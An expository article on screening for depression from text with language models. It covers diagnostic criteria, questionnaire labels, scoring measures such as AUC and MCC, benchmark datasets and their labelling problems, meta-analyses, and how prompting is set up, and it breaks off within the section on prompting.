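# Screening for depression from text with large language models: prompting, embeddings, MentalBERT and fine-tuned models compared

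## Depression screening and how a text-based screen is scored

Text-based depression screening uses a computer program to estimate, from what a person writes or says, whether that person is probably depressed. The text may be an interview transcript, an answer to an open question, a diary entry or a forum post. Early programs mostly counted words. Most recent ones use language models, which are neural networks that learn the patterns of a language from very large amounts of text. Large language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers test all these methods on people who already have a reference label, usually a questionnaire score or a clinician's diagnosis, and count how often the program's answer agrees with it. The program's score therefore depends on what the label represents and how the researchers count agreement, as well as on the model.

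### Depression, screening and diagnosis

Depression, or depressive disorder, is a lasting low mood or loss of pleasure and interest. WHO's *Depression*, the World Health Organization's public summary, separates it from ordinary changes of mood by its duration: most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Many clinicians work from the criteria in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American handbook of psychiatric diagnosis. SAMHSA's *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes on the National Survey* (2016), a report from the US agency for mental health services, lists the nine symptoms:

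- depressed mood
- loss of interest or pleasure
- a marked change in weight or appetite
- disturbed sleep
- agitation or slowness that other people can see
- fatigue
- a sense of worthlessness or excessive guilt
- trouble thinking or concentrating
- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

A major depressive episode requires at least five of these symptoms, and one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause real distress or impairment. The clinician must then rule out other explanations, such as a drug, a thyroid disorder, or a psychotic illness, and check for a past manic episode, which would point to bipolar disorder.

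*Screening, case finding and prevention principles*, guidance from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), describes screening as examining people without symptoms to classify them as likely or unlikely to have a disease. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Final Recommendation Statement* recommends screening all adults for depression regardless of risk factors. The Task Force's text, as reprinted by Guideline Central, adds that every positive result should lead to further assessment to confirm the diagnosis and determine how severe the symptoms are.

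In research, that further assessment is usually an interview, which may be semi-structured or fully structured. In an abstract for the 2018 symposium *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, Levis, Benedetti and colleagues liken a semi-structured interview to a guided diagnostic conversation. The clinician asks standard questions but may probe further, and uses judgement to decide whether a symptom is present. In a fully structured interview, a lay interviewer reads the questions word for word and adds nothing. Researchers tend to regard fully structured interviews as more repeatable but possibly less valid.

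### The questionnaires behind the labels

Most of this research takes its depression labels from the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9; Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001), which has one item for each of the nine DSM symptoms of depression. Patients rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the last two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") through 1 ("several days") and 2 ("more than half the days") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Total scores range from 0 to 27.

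The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without its ninth item, on thoughts of death or self-harm, so its maximum score is 24. Survey teams may omit that item because some interviewers lack mental health training, as was the case in the US health survey used in *Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care*. Omitting it barely changes total scores, because active thoughts of self-harm are uncommon in the general population.

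A total of 10 or more is the usual positive screen on both versions. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites pooled data on 44,503 people in which a cutoff of 10 gave the PHQ-9 its best combined sensitivity and specificity against semi-structured interviews. The cutoff also has an arithmetical basis. Kroenke and colleagues count a symptom towards major depression when the patient has had it on more than half the days. Each such symptom scores 2 points, so five of them make 10.

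A person can score 10 on the PHQ-8 without meeting its rule for any depressive disorder. Someone who marks one symptom as "nearly every day" and the other seven as "several days" reaches 10 with only one symptom frequent enough to count. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) reports on a telephone survey of 198,678 Americans, of whom 17,040 scored 10 or more. Of those high scorers, 49.7% met the questionnaire's rule for major depressive disorder and 23.9% met its rule for a milder depressive disorder. Another 22.8% had low mood or loss of interest without meeting either rule, and 3.5% had no sign of depression. No clinician interviewed them, so all of these percentages are based on the questionnaire alone. Papers on language models often describe test subjects as "depressed" on the basis of similar questionnaire scores.

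Studies also use three other scales as labels. The Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II) is another self-report form. A trained clinician fills in the Hamilton scale (HAMD) and the Montgomery–Åsberg scale (MADRS) after talking to the patient. Drug trials have long relied on the Hamilton scale, but Kroenke and colleagues say it takes 15 to 30 minutes, too long for many practices.

| Scale | Who rates | Items and range | Usual cutoffs | Sample item |
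|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 | Patient | 8 items, 0–24 | 10 for a positive screen | "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless" |
| PHQ-9 | Patient | 9 items, 0–27 | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" |
| BDI-II | Patient | 21 items, 0–63 | 14 mild, 20 moderate, 29 severe | Sadness: a choice of four statements, from not sad to unbearably sad |
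| HAMD (17-item version) | Clinician | 17 items, 0–52 | 8 mild, 17 moderate, 24 severe | Depressed mood, from 0 to 4 |
| MADRS | Clinician | 10 items, 0–60 | 7 mild, 20 moderate, 35 severe | Apparent sadness, judged from speech, face and posture, from 0 to 6 |

The bands for the two clinician-rated scales vary somewhat between authors. A study that splits its participants at a HAMD score of 8 is testing for something different from one that splits them at 17, even if both papers call the upper group depressed.

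### Why words might carry a signal

In cognitive models of depression, as *My Sadness* summarises them, depressed people turn their attention towards themselves and judge emotional information more negatively. Self-focus should lead them to use "I", "me" and "my" more often, and the negative bias should lead them to use more words of sadness, pain and anger. Both patterns appear in the data. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a review of reviews, describes the pronoun link as weak but well replicated, citing a meta-analysis by Edwards and Holtzman that found it across age groups, in men and women, and in speech as well as writing. People also mention symptoms and treatment directly, with words such as "sleep", "therapy" and "side effects".

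The markers vary with the topic and the language, though. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, asked students to recall good and bad memories. Those with depressive symptoms used more negative words in both tasks, but more first-person pronouns only when recalling bad memories. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link between first-person pronouns and the severity of depression in Korean, whose speakers often drop these pronouns. All its participants had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which may also have weakened the link. No single word count is accurate enough to screen individuals, so programs combine many features of a text, and increasingly they use features learned by a language model.

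### Encoders, generative models and the four methods

A program has to turn words into numbers before it can classify text. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, sorted 129 published results by how the researchers did this. In 28 of them, the numbers were word frequencies or counts from psychological word lists. Another 31 used older word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. The largest group, 48, used transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and GPT, which represent each word differently depending on the words around it. The remaining 22 mixed several kinds.

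BERT is an encoder, while GPT is a generative model. In pretraining, BERT learns to fill in hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. It can then convert a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, but it does not generate text. To get a judgement about depression, a researcher adds a small classifier and trains it on labelled cases to output a probability of depression for each person. A generative model learns to predict the next word from the words before it, and produces text by doing so repeatedly. A user can therefore ask it a question in plain language, without labelled cases, and get a written answer such as "yes", "12" or a paragraph of reasoning. Researchers can also extract embeddings from a generative model or fit a classifier to one.

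From these two kinds of model come the four methods that the literature compares:

- In prompting, the researcher gives a general generative model the text along with an instruction, such as to estimate the person's PHQ-8 total, and takes the reply as the prediction.
- In the embedding method, a pretrained model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the researcher trains a separate, much smaller classifier on those lists.
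- A domain-specific encoder such as MentalBERT is an encoder whose developers continued its pretraining on text from one field, in this case mental-health forums, before anyone trained it to classify.
- With a fine-tuned generative model, the researcher continues the training of a GPT-style model on labelled cases until it gives the wanted answer directly.

### Scoring yes-or-no answers

In an invented test of 100 people, 30 are depressed according to the reference label. The program flags 35 people, 21 of them correctly.

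| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 21 true positives (TP) | 9 false negatives (FN) | 30 |
| Not depressed | 14 false positives (FP) | 56 true negatives (TN) | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix, and every measure in the next table is calculated from its four inner cells. The last column gives each measure's value for a program that flags nobody.

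| Measure | Formula | Invented screen | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 21/30 = 0.70 | 0 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 56/70 = 0.80 | 1 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 21/35 = 0.60 | undefined (0/0) |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 77/100 = 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| F1, depressed class | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 42/65 = 0.65 | 0 |
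| F1, non-depressed class | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 112/135 = 0.83 | 140/170 = 0.82 |
| Macro-F1 | mean of the two F1 values | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | (TP×TN − FP×FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 1,050/2,186 = 0.48 | 0 by convention |

Sensitivity is the share of depressed people the program flags, and specificity is the share of people without depression it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged people who are depressed. Here it is six in ten, and it would be lower in a population where depression is rarer. With only 30 depressed people in the test, three more or fewer correct flags would change sensitivity by ten percentage points, so small differences between models on a group this size mean very little.

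Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the easiest measure to understand, but it can be misleading. Because 70 of the 100 people are not depressed, a program that flags nobody scores 70% without finding a single depressed person. The invented screen's 77% is only seven points higher. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, call such a program the trivial majority classifier, which learns which class is larger and gives everyone that label. Its accuracy rises as the sample becomes more lopsided, so readers need to know the share of depressed people in the test to interpret an accuracy figure.

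Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by giving the two classes equal weight. A program that flags nobody, a program that flags everybody and a coin toss all score 0.50. The choice of measure may matter in practice. When Fisher and colleagues pooled the published results, average accuracy was 0.80 and average balanced accuracy was 0.71. The two averages cover different sets of studies (43 and 16), so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap.

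F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low if either one is low. It does not count true negatives, and its value depends on which class the researcher treats as positive. In the invented test, the same predictions give an F1 of 0.65 for the depressed class and 0.83 for the non-depressed class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.74. Some papers instead report a weighted F1, which weights each class by its size and here comes to 0.77. If a paper reports only "F1", the reader cannot tell which of these four values it means. Even a trivial program that flags all 100 people gets an F1 of 0.46 for the depressed class.

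The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between predictions and labels when both are written as zeros and ones. It runs from −1 (every answer wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to +1. Chicco and Jurman prefer it to accuracy and F1 because it is high only when a program does well on both classes, and because swapping which class is called positive does not change it. The formula gives 0/0 for a program that flags nobody, but they show by a limiting argument that 0 is the sensible value. The invented screen's coefficient of 0.48 looks much more modest than its 77% accuracy.

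### AUC and the need for graded scores

All the measures so far describe a program's performance at one threshold. Many programs produce a graded score, such as a probability of 0.63 or an estimated PHQ-8 total of 12, and someone has to choose the score at which a person counts as depressed. A lower threshold identifies more depressed people but also produces more false positives. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every possible threshold, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate (1 − specificity) on the horizontal axis. AUC is the area under that curve.

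The same number has a more intuitive meaning. Pick one depressed and one non-depressed person at random; AUC is the chance that the depressed one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(depressed score > non-depressed score) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

Suppose a model gives three depressed people scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two non-depressed people scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each depressed person with each non-depressed person gives six pairs. The depressed person scores higher in five of them, all except the pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

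A program that answers only yes or no has just two scores, 1 and 0, and most of the ranking information is gone. The invented screen shows what happens. Its 30 depressed and 70 non-depressed people form 2,100 pairs:

- In 21 × 56 = 1,176 pairs the program flagged the depressed person and not the other, which is a win.
- In 9 × 14 = 126 pairs it did the reverse.
- In the remaining 798 pairs it gave both people the same answer, which is a tie.

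AUC is therefore (1,176 + 399) / 2,100 = 0.75, exactly the balanced accuracy. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that this always happens:

sensitivity × specificity + ½ [sensitivity × (1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity) × specificity] = ½ (sensitivity + specificity)

Without the half-credit for ties, only the first term remains, and the invented screen drops to 0.56. Not all software gives this credit. Muschelli ran standard routines in R, Python, SAS and Stata on one table of 169 cases. Nearly all returned 0.604, but one Stata command returned 0.364, the value with no credit for ties.

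Reducing a graded score to a yes-or-no answer can lower its AUC. Using the full range of PHQ-9 totals, Kroenke and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.95 for major depression in 580 patients. At the cutoff of 10, sensitivity and specificity were both 88%, so the AUC for the same patients would be 0.88 if only the positive and negative results were kept. Comparing an AUC computed from a prompted model's yes-or-no answers with the AUC of a classifier that gives graded probabilities puts the prompted model at a similar disadvantage. Muschelli suggests comparing sensitivity and specificity instead, with the graded predictor at its best threshold. Researchers can also get a graded score from a prompted model by asking for a symptom total or by using the probability the model assigns to the word "yes".

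AUC has critics even when the scores are graded. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) disputes that the ROC curve has any coherent use in clinical decisions. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are calculated from people whose condition the researcher already knows, whereas a doctor has a test result and wants to know the chance that the patient is ill. This is a fair objection to using AUC to guide treatment, but a weaker one to using it to compare how well two models rank the same people. The doctor needs the test's precision, which in the invented example is 21 depressed people out of the 35 flagged.

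## The texts and labels the models are tested on

Researchers test depression-screening models on social media posts, interview transcripts, and writing or speech that they ask people to produce. The choice of text largely determines which labels they can get. Researchers who run interviews can give every participant a questionnaire or a clinical assessment, while those who download public posts rarely have contact with the people who wrote them and have to infer depression from the posts.

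### Social media posts

Most of these datasets come from Twitter or from Reddit, a site made up of thousands of topic forums. A common label is a self-declared diagnosis. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) describes how the makers of a Twitter dataset called CLPsych produced theirs:

1. They searched public tweets for statements such as "I have been diagnosed with depression".
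2. Clinical and computational researchers read the matches and kept those that looked authentic.
3. From a random pool of users they drew controls with a similar mix of ages and genders, both estimated by computer.
4. They downloaded up to 3,000 of each user's most recent tweets.

The 2021 study excluded people with fewer than 100 tweets, which left 475 users in the depressed group and 475 controls. The Reddit Self-Reported Depression Diagnosis dataset (RSDD) was built in much the same way but is larger. According to *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), it holds the posting histories of about 9,900 users who reported a diagnosis and about 107,000 controls with similar levels of activity. Nobody confirmed the diagnoses, and some of the controls are presumably depressed people who never mentioned it. A PHQ-9 score covers the last two weeks, but a self-reported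 diagnosis isn't tied to a fixed period, so a user who reported one may have been well when writing most of the posts given to the model.

Labelling posts by forum takes less work. In SWMH, another Reddit collection, a post counts as depression-related if it appeared in a depression forum, but such forums also attract relatives and curious people. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) criticises both forum membership and self-declaration as poorly validated. It adds that even people's direct answers about whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression agree only modestly with semi-structured interviews.

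Other teams have annotators read each post. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist marked sentences in the posts for the nine DSM symptoms of depression. DepSeverity, which *InterMind* (2024) uses as test data, sorts 3,553 Reddit posts into four severity levels, from minimal to severe. DepressionEmo labels posts with emotions such as emptiness and hopelessness, so a good result on it shows that a model can recognise these emotions in text, but not that it can identify people with depression.

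A few projects have obtained questionnaire answers or medical records for the people who wrote the posts. eRisk, a yearly competition on detecting risks from Reddit posts, began with self-declared diagnoses, but in some later rounds its organisers also had users fill in the Beck inventory. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* linked the Facebook posts of 999 consenting patients to the diagnoses in their medical records. *Social Behavior and Mental Health* (2021), a survey of the field, identified only one social media study of depression that had used clinical interviews to check its accuracy.

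### Labels made from the words the model reads

Suppose an annotator reads an invented post, "I feel worthless and nothing will ever change." If the annotation guidelines list worthlessness and hopelessness as signs of depression, the annotator labels the post "depressed". A model that picks up the same signs gives the same label, and the researchers count this as a correct detection of depression. But the match doesn't show whether the author is depressed, because the post may be a copied song lyric.

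The choice of label can have a large effect on a program's scores. Suppose 100 people write one post each, and annotators label 30 of the posts "depressed" because they contain despairing language of this sort. A program that searches for the same language flags the same 30, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 1.00. Now suppose the label comes from the PHQ-9 instead. Of the 100 people, 30 score 10 or more, but only 15 of these wrote a despairing post. The other 15 wrote about football or their holidays. The program still flags the same 30 posts, so it finds 15 of the 30 depressed people and wrongly flags 15 of the other 70. Its sensitivity falls to 0.50 and its specificity to 0.79. Its accuracy is 0.70, the same as if it had flagged nobody.

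Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, made almost this comparison with real data. Their 1,006 Twitter users filled in a depression questionnaire and eight others, and shared a year of tweets. The same type of classifier, trained on word-category counts, reached an AUC of 0.83 when the team defined depression by keywords in the tweets, but only 0.56, barely above chance, when they defined it by the questionnaire. People who used the keywords scored higher for depression on average, but the link was far too weak to identify individuals.

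This may help to explain why scores on annotated posts are so high. Hasan and Saquer (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, cite F1 scores of about 93–99% on four sets of Reddit posts with human-verified labels. The tasks include detecting suicidal ideation and bipolar disorder, so these scores are not directly comparable with those for depression. Still, hardly any study that takes its labels from a questionnaire or a clinician reports scores close to these.

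An annotator's reading is the right reference if the task is to find posts that mention a symptom, but the test set still has to resemble the posts the program will be used on. *ReDSM5* and similar datasets concentrate on text about depression, while most online writing is about other things. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) compared its method with a baseline whose symptom classifier was trained only on sentences containing symptoms. The baseline scored a macro-F1 of about 0.9 on test data of the same kind, but on ordinary tweets it confidently labelled sports banter as showing depressive symptoms.

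### Self-declared labels tested on patients

Self-declared diagnoses are less circular as labels than annotated posts, because the model reads a person's whole posting history and not only the sentence that earned the label. But people who announce a diagnosis in public may write differently from other patients. The most direct test of such labels concerns schizophrenia, not depression. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained one classifier on each of four types of label, using word frequencies and psychological word lists. They first scored each classifier by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of a dataset and testing on the rest. They then tested all four on the same 20 patients with a clinical diagnosis of schizophrenia and 9 healthy controls.

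| Label used for training | People with the label / controls | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the 29 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a schizophrenia support group on Twitter | 861 / 539 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Declares a diagnosis on Twitter | 412 / 345 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Declares a diagnosis that clinicians judged genuine | 153 / 107 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Has a clinical diagnosis | 68 / 46 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

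The classifier with the best score on its own data did worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 was worse than guessing, meaning it usually scored the healthy person higher than the patient. Individual errors suggest that it had learned to detect talk about mental health, because followers of a support group include charities, carers and clinicians. It flagged a healthy participant whose posts contained words such as "mental" and "ill". The third classifier missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

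The size of the drop is uncertain because, with only 29 people, any of these AUCs could be off by 0.15 or more. The first three classifiers were also trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts from the patients and their controls came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues argue that the language of the two sites was equivalent, citing similarities of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for controls. Yet they treat a score of 0.907 on a similar measure, between the patients' posts and those of the support group's followers, as evidence of a mismatch. The clinically trained classifier may also have had an unfair advantage. Of the 88 patients, 73 supplied Facebook data, but only 32 of the 55 controls did, so differences between the sites could have helped it separate the two groups. The study still gives good reason to distrust a high score on self-declared labels until someone has tested the model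 on patients. No test of comparable design for depression has become standard. Some researchers have narrowed their claims instead. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) treats what people disclose on Reddit as expressions of distress and does not try to predict who is clinically ill.

### Interviews

Interview datasets are much smaller, but their labels are supposed to come from outside the transcript. Five recur in this literature. Most of the details below come from *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) and *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026).

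| Dataset | People | Interview | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 189 English speakers, 57 of them depressed | Virtual interviewer controlled by a hidden human | PHQ-8 |
| E-DAIC | 275 English speakers | Extends DAIC-WOZ with an automatic interviewer | PHQ-8 |
| CMDC | 78 Chinese speakers, 26 depressed | Twelve fixed questions | PHQ-9 or a diagnostic interview (accounts differ) |
| ANDROIDS | 116 Italian speakers, 64 depressed | Free conversation with few prompts | Clinician, using DSM criteria |
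| PDCH | Chinese patients | Clinical consultation | HAMD, 17 items |

The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ) drew its participants from the general public and from US veterans around Los Angeles, according to *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*. Each participant sat alone in a room and talked for 5 to 20 minutes with Ellie, an animated figure on a screen. A person in another room chose Ellie's lines from a set of 191. The conversation opened with neutral questions, moved on to symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress, and ended with lighter questions so that participants would not leave upset. Transcripts average about 2,750 tokens (words or pieces of words).

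The label is each person's PHQ-8 total, split at 10. Participants filled in the form themselves, so, unlike an annotator's reading, the label does not depend on the transcript. Much of the form's content still overlaps with the interview's, because Ellie asks about sleep, mood and past diagnoses. Her side of the transcript can also reveal the label, since some of her questions depend on earlier answers. The organisers divided the 189 interviews into 107 for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing. E-DAIC has 163, 56 and 56, and Ishikawa and Duke found its test set too small to rank similar models reliably. Watawana and colleagues corrected several E-DAIC labels that contradicted the participants' PHQ scores.

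The depressed and control groups in ANDROIDS are matched on age, gender and education. The dataset was released without transcripts, so every team that tests a language model on it has to generate its own by speech recognition. Later papers give different sources for CMDC's labels. *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction* (2024) gives the PHQ-9, whereas Fisher and colleagues list the MINI, a short structured diagnostic interview. PDCH has a clinician's Hamilton rating but no agreed cutoff, so Ishikawa and Duke score every model on it three times, with cutoffs of 8, 17 and 24.

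A clinician's rating also sometimes comes from the same conversation the model reads. In *Using deeply time-series semantics to assess depressive symptoms*, the transcripts come from 387 recordings of the Hamilton interview itself. The rater asked about guilt, sleep and appetite and scored the answers, and the model then tried to predict the score from those answers. The CAMI dataset in *LLAMADRS* (2025) works the same way, with 541 interviews of 277 psychiatric inpatients rated on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale. This is a fair test of whether a program could take over scoring from a trained rater. It is much easier than finding depression in a conversation about something else, so results from the two tasks should not go into one ranking.

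### Diaries, memories and other elicited texts

Researchers can also ask people to produce text for a study and collect the label at the same time. The largest such dataset in recent work on language models is TREND-P, from *DepressLLM* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The team asked 3,699 people at two South Korean hospitals, some with psychiatric conditions and some healthy, to describe one joyful and one painful memory. The transcripts are short, averaging 364 tokens. All participants filled in the PHQ-9, and 562 (15%) scored 10 or more. Almost six in ten participants were aged 60 or over, an age group that social media datasets mostly miss. For a second dataset, VEMOD, the same team had 265 workers from call centres and a public agency record voice entries about their mood and stress three times a day for two weeks. One person's combined entries come to about 3,100 tokens.

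Fisher and colleagues list several smaller examples. Shin and colleagues collected 428 diary entries from 91 Koreans, with PHQ-9 labels. Parkeaw and colleagues had 373 Thai participants complete the PHQ-9 and 34 unfinished sentences about family, society, health and themselves. Clinician ratings are less common, but Ku, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Voice Journaling for Depressive Symptoms in Youth*, gave adults aged 18 to 24 the Hamilton scale before and after a week of spoken diaries. All had at least mild symptoms at the start, so their data are suited to tracking change but cannot be used to test whether a model separates depressed people from healthy ones.

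*Multimodal Multitask Learning for Predicting Depression Severity and Suicide Risk* uses speech from 100 patients with depression from a Taiwanese hospital and 100 matched controls, who each talked for a minute about their recent feelings and circumstances. Recruiting this way produced few intermediate cases, with 106 of the 200 participants having no depression on the Hamilton scale, 73 having severe depression and 21 falling in between. Separating the two ends of the scale is far easier than screening a general population, where most of the doubtful cases lie in the middle.

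Questionnaire labels also contain errors. Moon and colleagues had two psychiatrists review 16 cases in which their fine-tuned model, also called DepressLLM, was very confident but contradicted the PHQ-9. Both psychiatrists agreed with the model in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other in the other four. They suggested that some participants had little awareness of their own mood, or had physical complaints that raised their PHQ-9 totals. The review method limits how far this supports the model. The psychiatrists were co-authors, judged from the same short narratives that the model had read, and assessed its explanations as they went, so their verdicts resemble an annotator's label more than a diagnosis. They also complained that several narratives contained little about the person's current mood.

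### Two meta-analyses

Fisher and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which averages results across studies, of 123 papers that predicted adults' depression from their own words and checked the predictions against a questionnaire or a clinical diagnosis. They left out studies based only on social media, partly because many of these derive the depression label from the text itself. DAIC-WOZ and related datasets supplied 73 of the 129 results, but the team used only one result per dataset for the averages, so DAIC has less weight there than in the published literature.

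The pooled AUC was 0.79. Average accuracy was 0.80 (95% CI 0.76 to 0.83), and balanced accuracy was 0.71 (95% CI 0.63 to 0.78). One of the listed studies, by De Hond and colleagues, shows why balanced accuracy deserves more attention. They looked for depression in emails from 4,070 cancer patients, of whom 127 had a recorded diagnosis. Their model found only 13% of the depressed patients, yet its accuracy was 0.925, and a model that flagged nobody would have scored about 0.97.

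Accuracy averaged 0.84 across 18 studies of structured clinical interviews and 0.75 across 18 studies that used open-ended questions. In Fisher and colleagues' regressions, text source was the only study feature that predicted accuracy, and it explained just 13.6% of the variation. They suggest that direct questions about mood draw out clearer signs of depression. That is plausible, but the interview studies also recruited different kinds of people, and many of them compared diagnosed patients with healthy controls.

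Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) were stricter in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*. They accepted only clinicians' diagnoses and the PHQ-9 as labels, and they excluded models built solely on public datasets such as DAIC-WOZ. Of the 451 papers they screened in full, they excluded 253 because of their labels alone. After all exclusions, 15 models from 11 studies remained. The pooled correlation between predictions and labels was r = 0.605 (0.498 to 0.693), which they calculated from each model's sensitivity and specificity. If the two are assumed to be equal, reversing the standard conversion gives about 80% for both. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would be expected to fall, is 0.140 to 0.851, or 56% to 95% by the same conversion.

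The models with clinician labels averaged r = 0.688 and those with self-report labels 0.500, or roughly 85% and 74%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the label has a decisive influence on performance, but their table cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the type of text. All seven self-report models used written text such as essays and messages, while seven of the eight clinician-labelled models used transcribed speech. Three of those eight also come from a single Thai study, which Zhang and colleagues count as three separate samples of 80 people, whereas Fisher and colleagues list only 80 people in total.

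The reviews also differ on which methods work best. Zhang and colleagues found that embeddings did much better than traditional features such as word counts (0.741 against 0.514). In the other review, psychological word lists had the highest average accuracy, 0.86, compared with 0.81 for transformers. Neither result is good evidence about the methods, because each method was tested on different people with different labels. The averages are also a poor guide to current large language models, most of which appeared too late for either review.

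Both averages are probably too high, because both teams kept only the best model when a study had tried several. Suppose a study tests ten models on 50 people and each has a true accuracy of 0.75. Their measured accuracies will vary by chance around that value, with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 50) = 0.06. If the models' results are independent, the highest of the ten will be on average about 1.5 standard deviations above 0.75, or around 0.84, even though that model is no better than the rest. With 200 people, this inflation falls from about 0.09 to about 0.05. In practice, models tested on the same people tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation further but does not remove it. Both teams tested for publication bias and found none, but those tests are designed to detect missing studies, not weaker models that the teams left out of their averages.

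## Prompting a general language model without training

Prompting relies on what a model learned about depression and its questionnaires in pretraining, so researchers need labelled cases only to check its answers. In an early test, *The Capability of Large Language Models to Measure Psychiatric Functioning* (2023), researchers gave interview transcripts to Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, and asked it for a PHQ-8 total, a confidence estimate and reasons. Splitting its totals at the clinical cutoff identified depression with 80% accuracy. In later tests on DAIC-WOZ, accuracy ranged from under 50% to about 85%, depending on the model and the prompt.

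### From transcript to decision

The first choice is what text to put in the prompt. A DAIC-WOZ interview is short enough for most recent models to read whole, but limited memory can force cuts. Ignashina, Bondaronek and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors*, kept only the first and last 3,000 characters of long clinical notes for two of their models, because the middle mostly held examination findings and test results. The transcripts supplied with E-DAIC contain only the participants' answers, and a reply such as "Yes, I have" makes sense only with its question. Ali, Fouda and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health*, therefore transcribed the recordings again to include the questions.

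Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening*, used a long prompt. They told the model to act as a psychologist, listed the eight PHQ-8 symptoms and asked where in the transcript the patient showed each one, before asking for a table scoring each symptom from 0 to 3. Ali and colleagues used much shorter prompts, asking for only "Yes" or "No" and forbidding explanations.

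The model then draws each token of its reply from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should agree. Teferra and colleagues tried eleven temperatures with Llama 3 8B and recommend the range from 0.6 to 1.4, but their figures give little support for this. The F1 for loss of interest at the five settings in that range was 0.25, 0.67, 0.29, 0.50 and 0.29, which looks like noise.

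Finally, a program called a parser turns the reply into a decision. Ali and colleagues' parser searched for "yes" or "no" and marked the reply invalid if it found both or neither. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 9B often added unrequested explanations, which made their replies harder to parse.

### Four forms of answer

Suppose a participant says this (the passage and all the replies below are invented):

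> "I'm up until three most nights, so I'm tired all day. I used to play football on Thursdays but I can't be bothered any more. Work's okay. My sister keeps telling me to see someone."

| Answer form | Model's output | Step to a decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Yes" | None | Flagged |
| One total score | "12" | Compare with 10 | Flagged |
| Eight symptom scores | Interest 2, mood 1, sleep 2, tiredness 2, the other four 0 | Add up to 7, compare with 10 | Not flagged |
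| Probability of the answer token | "Yes" 0.57, "No" 0.38, anything else 0.05 | 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.60, compare with a chosen threshold | Flagged at 0.5, not at 0.7 |

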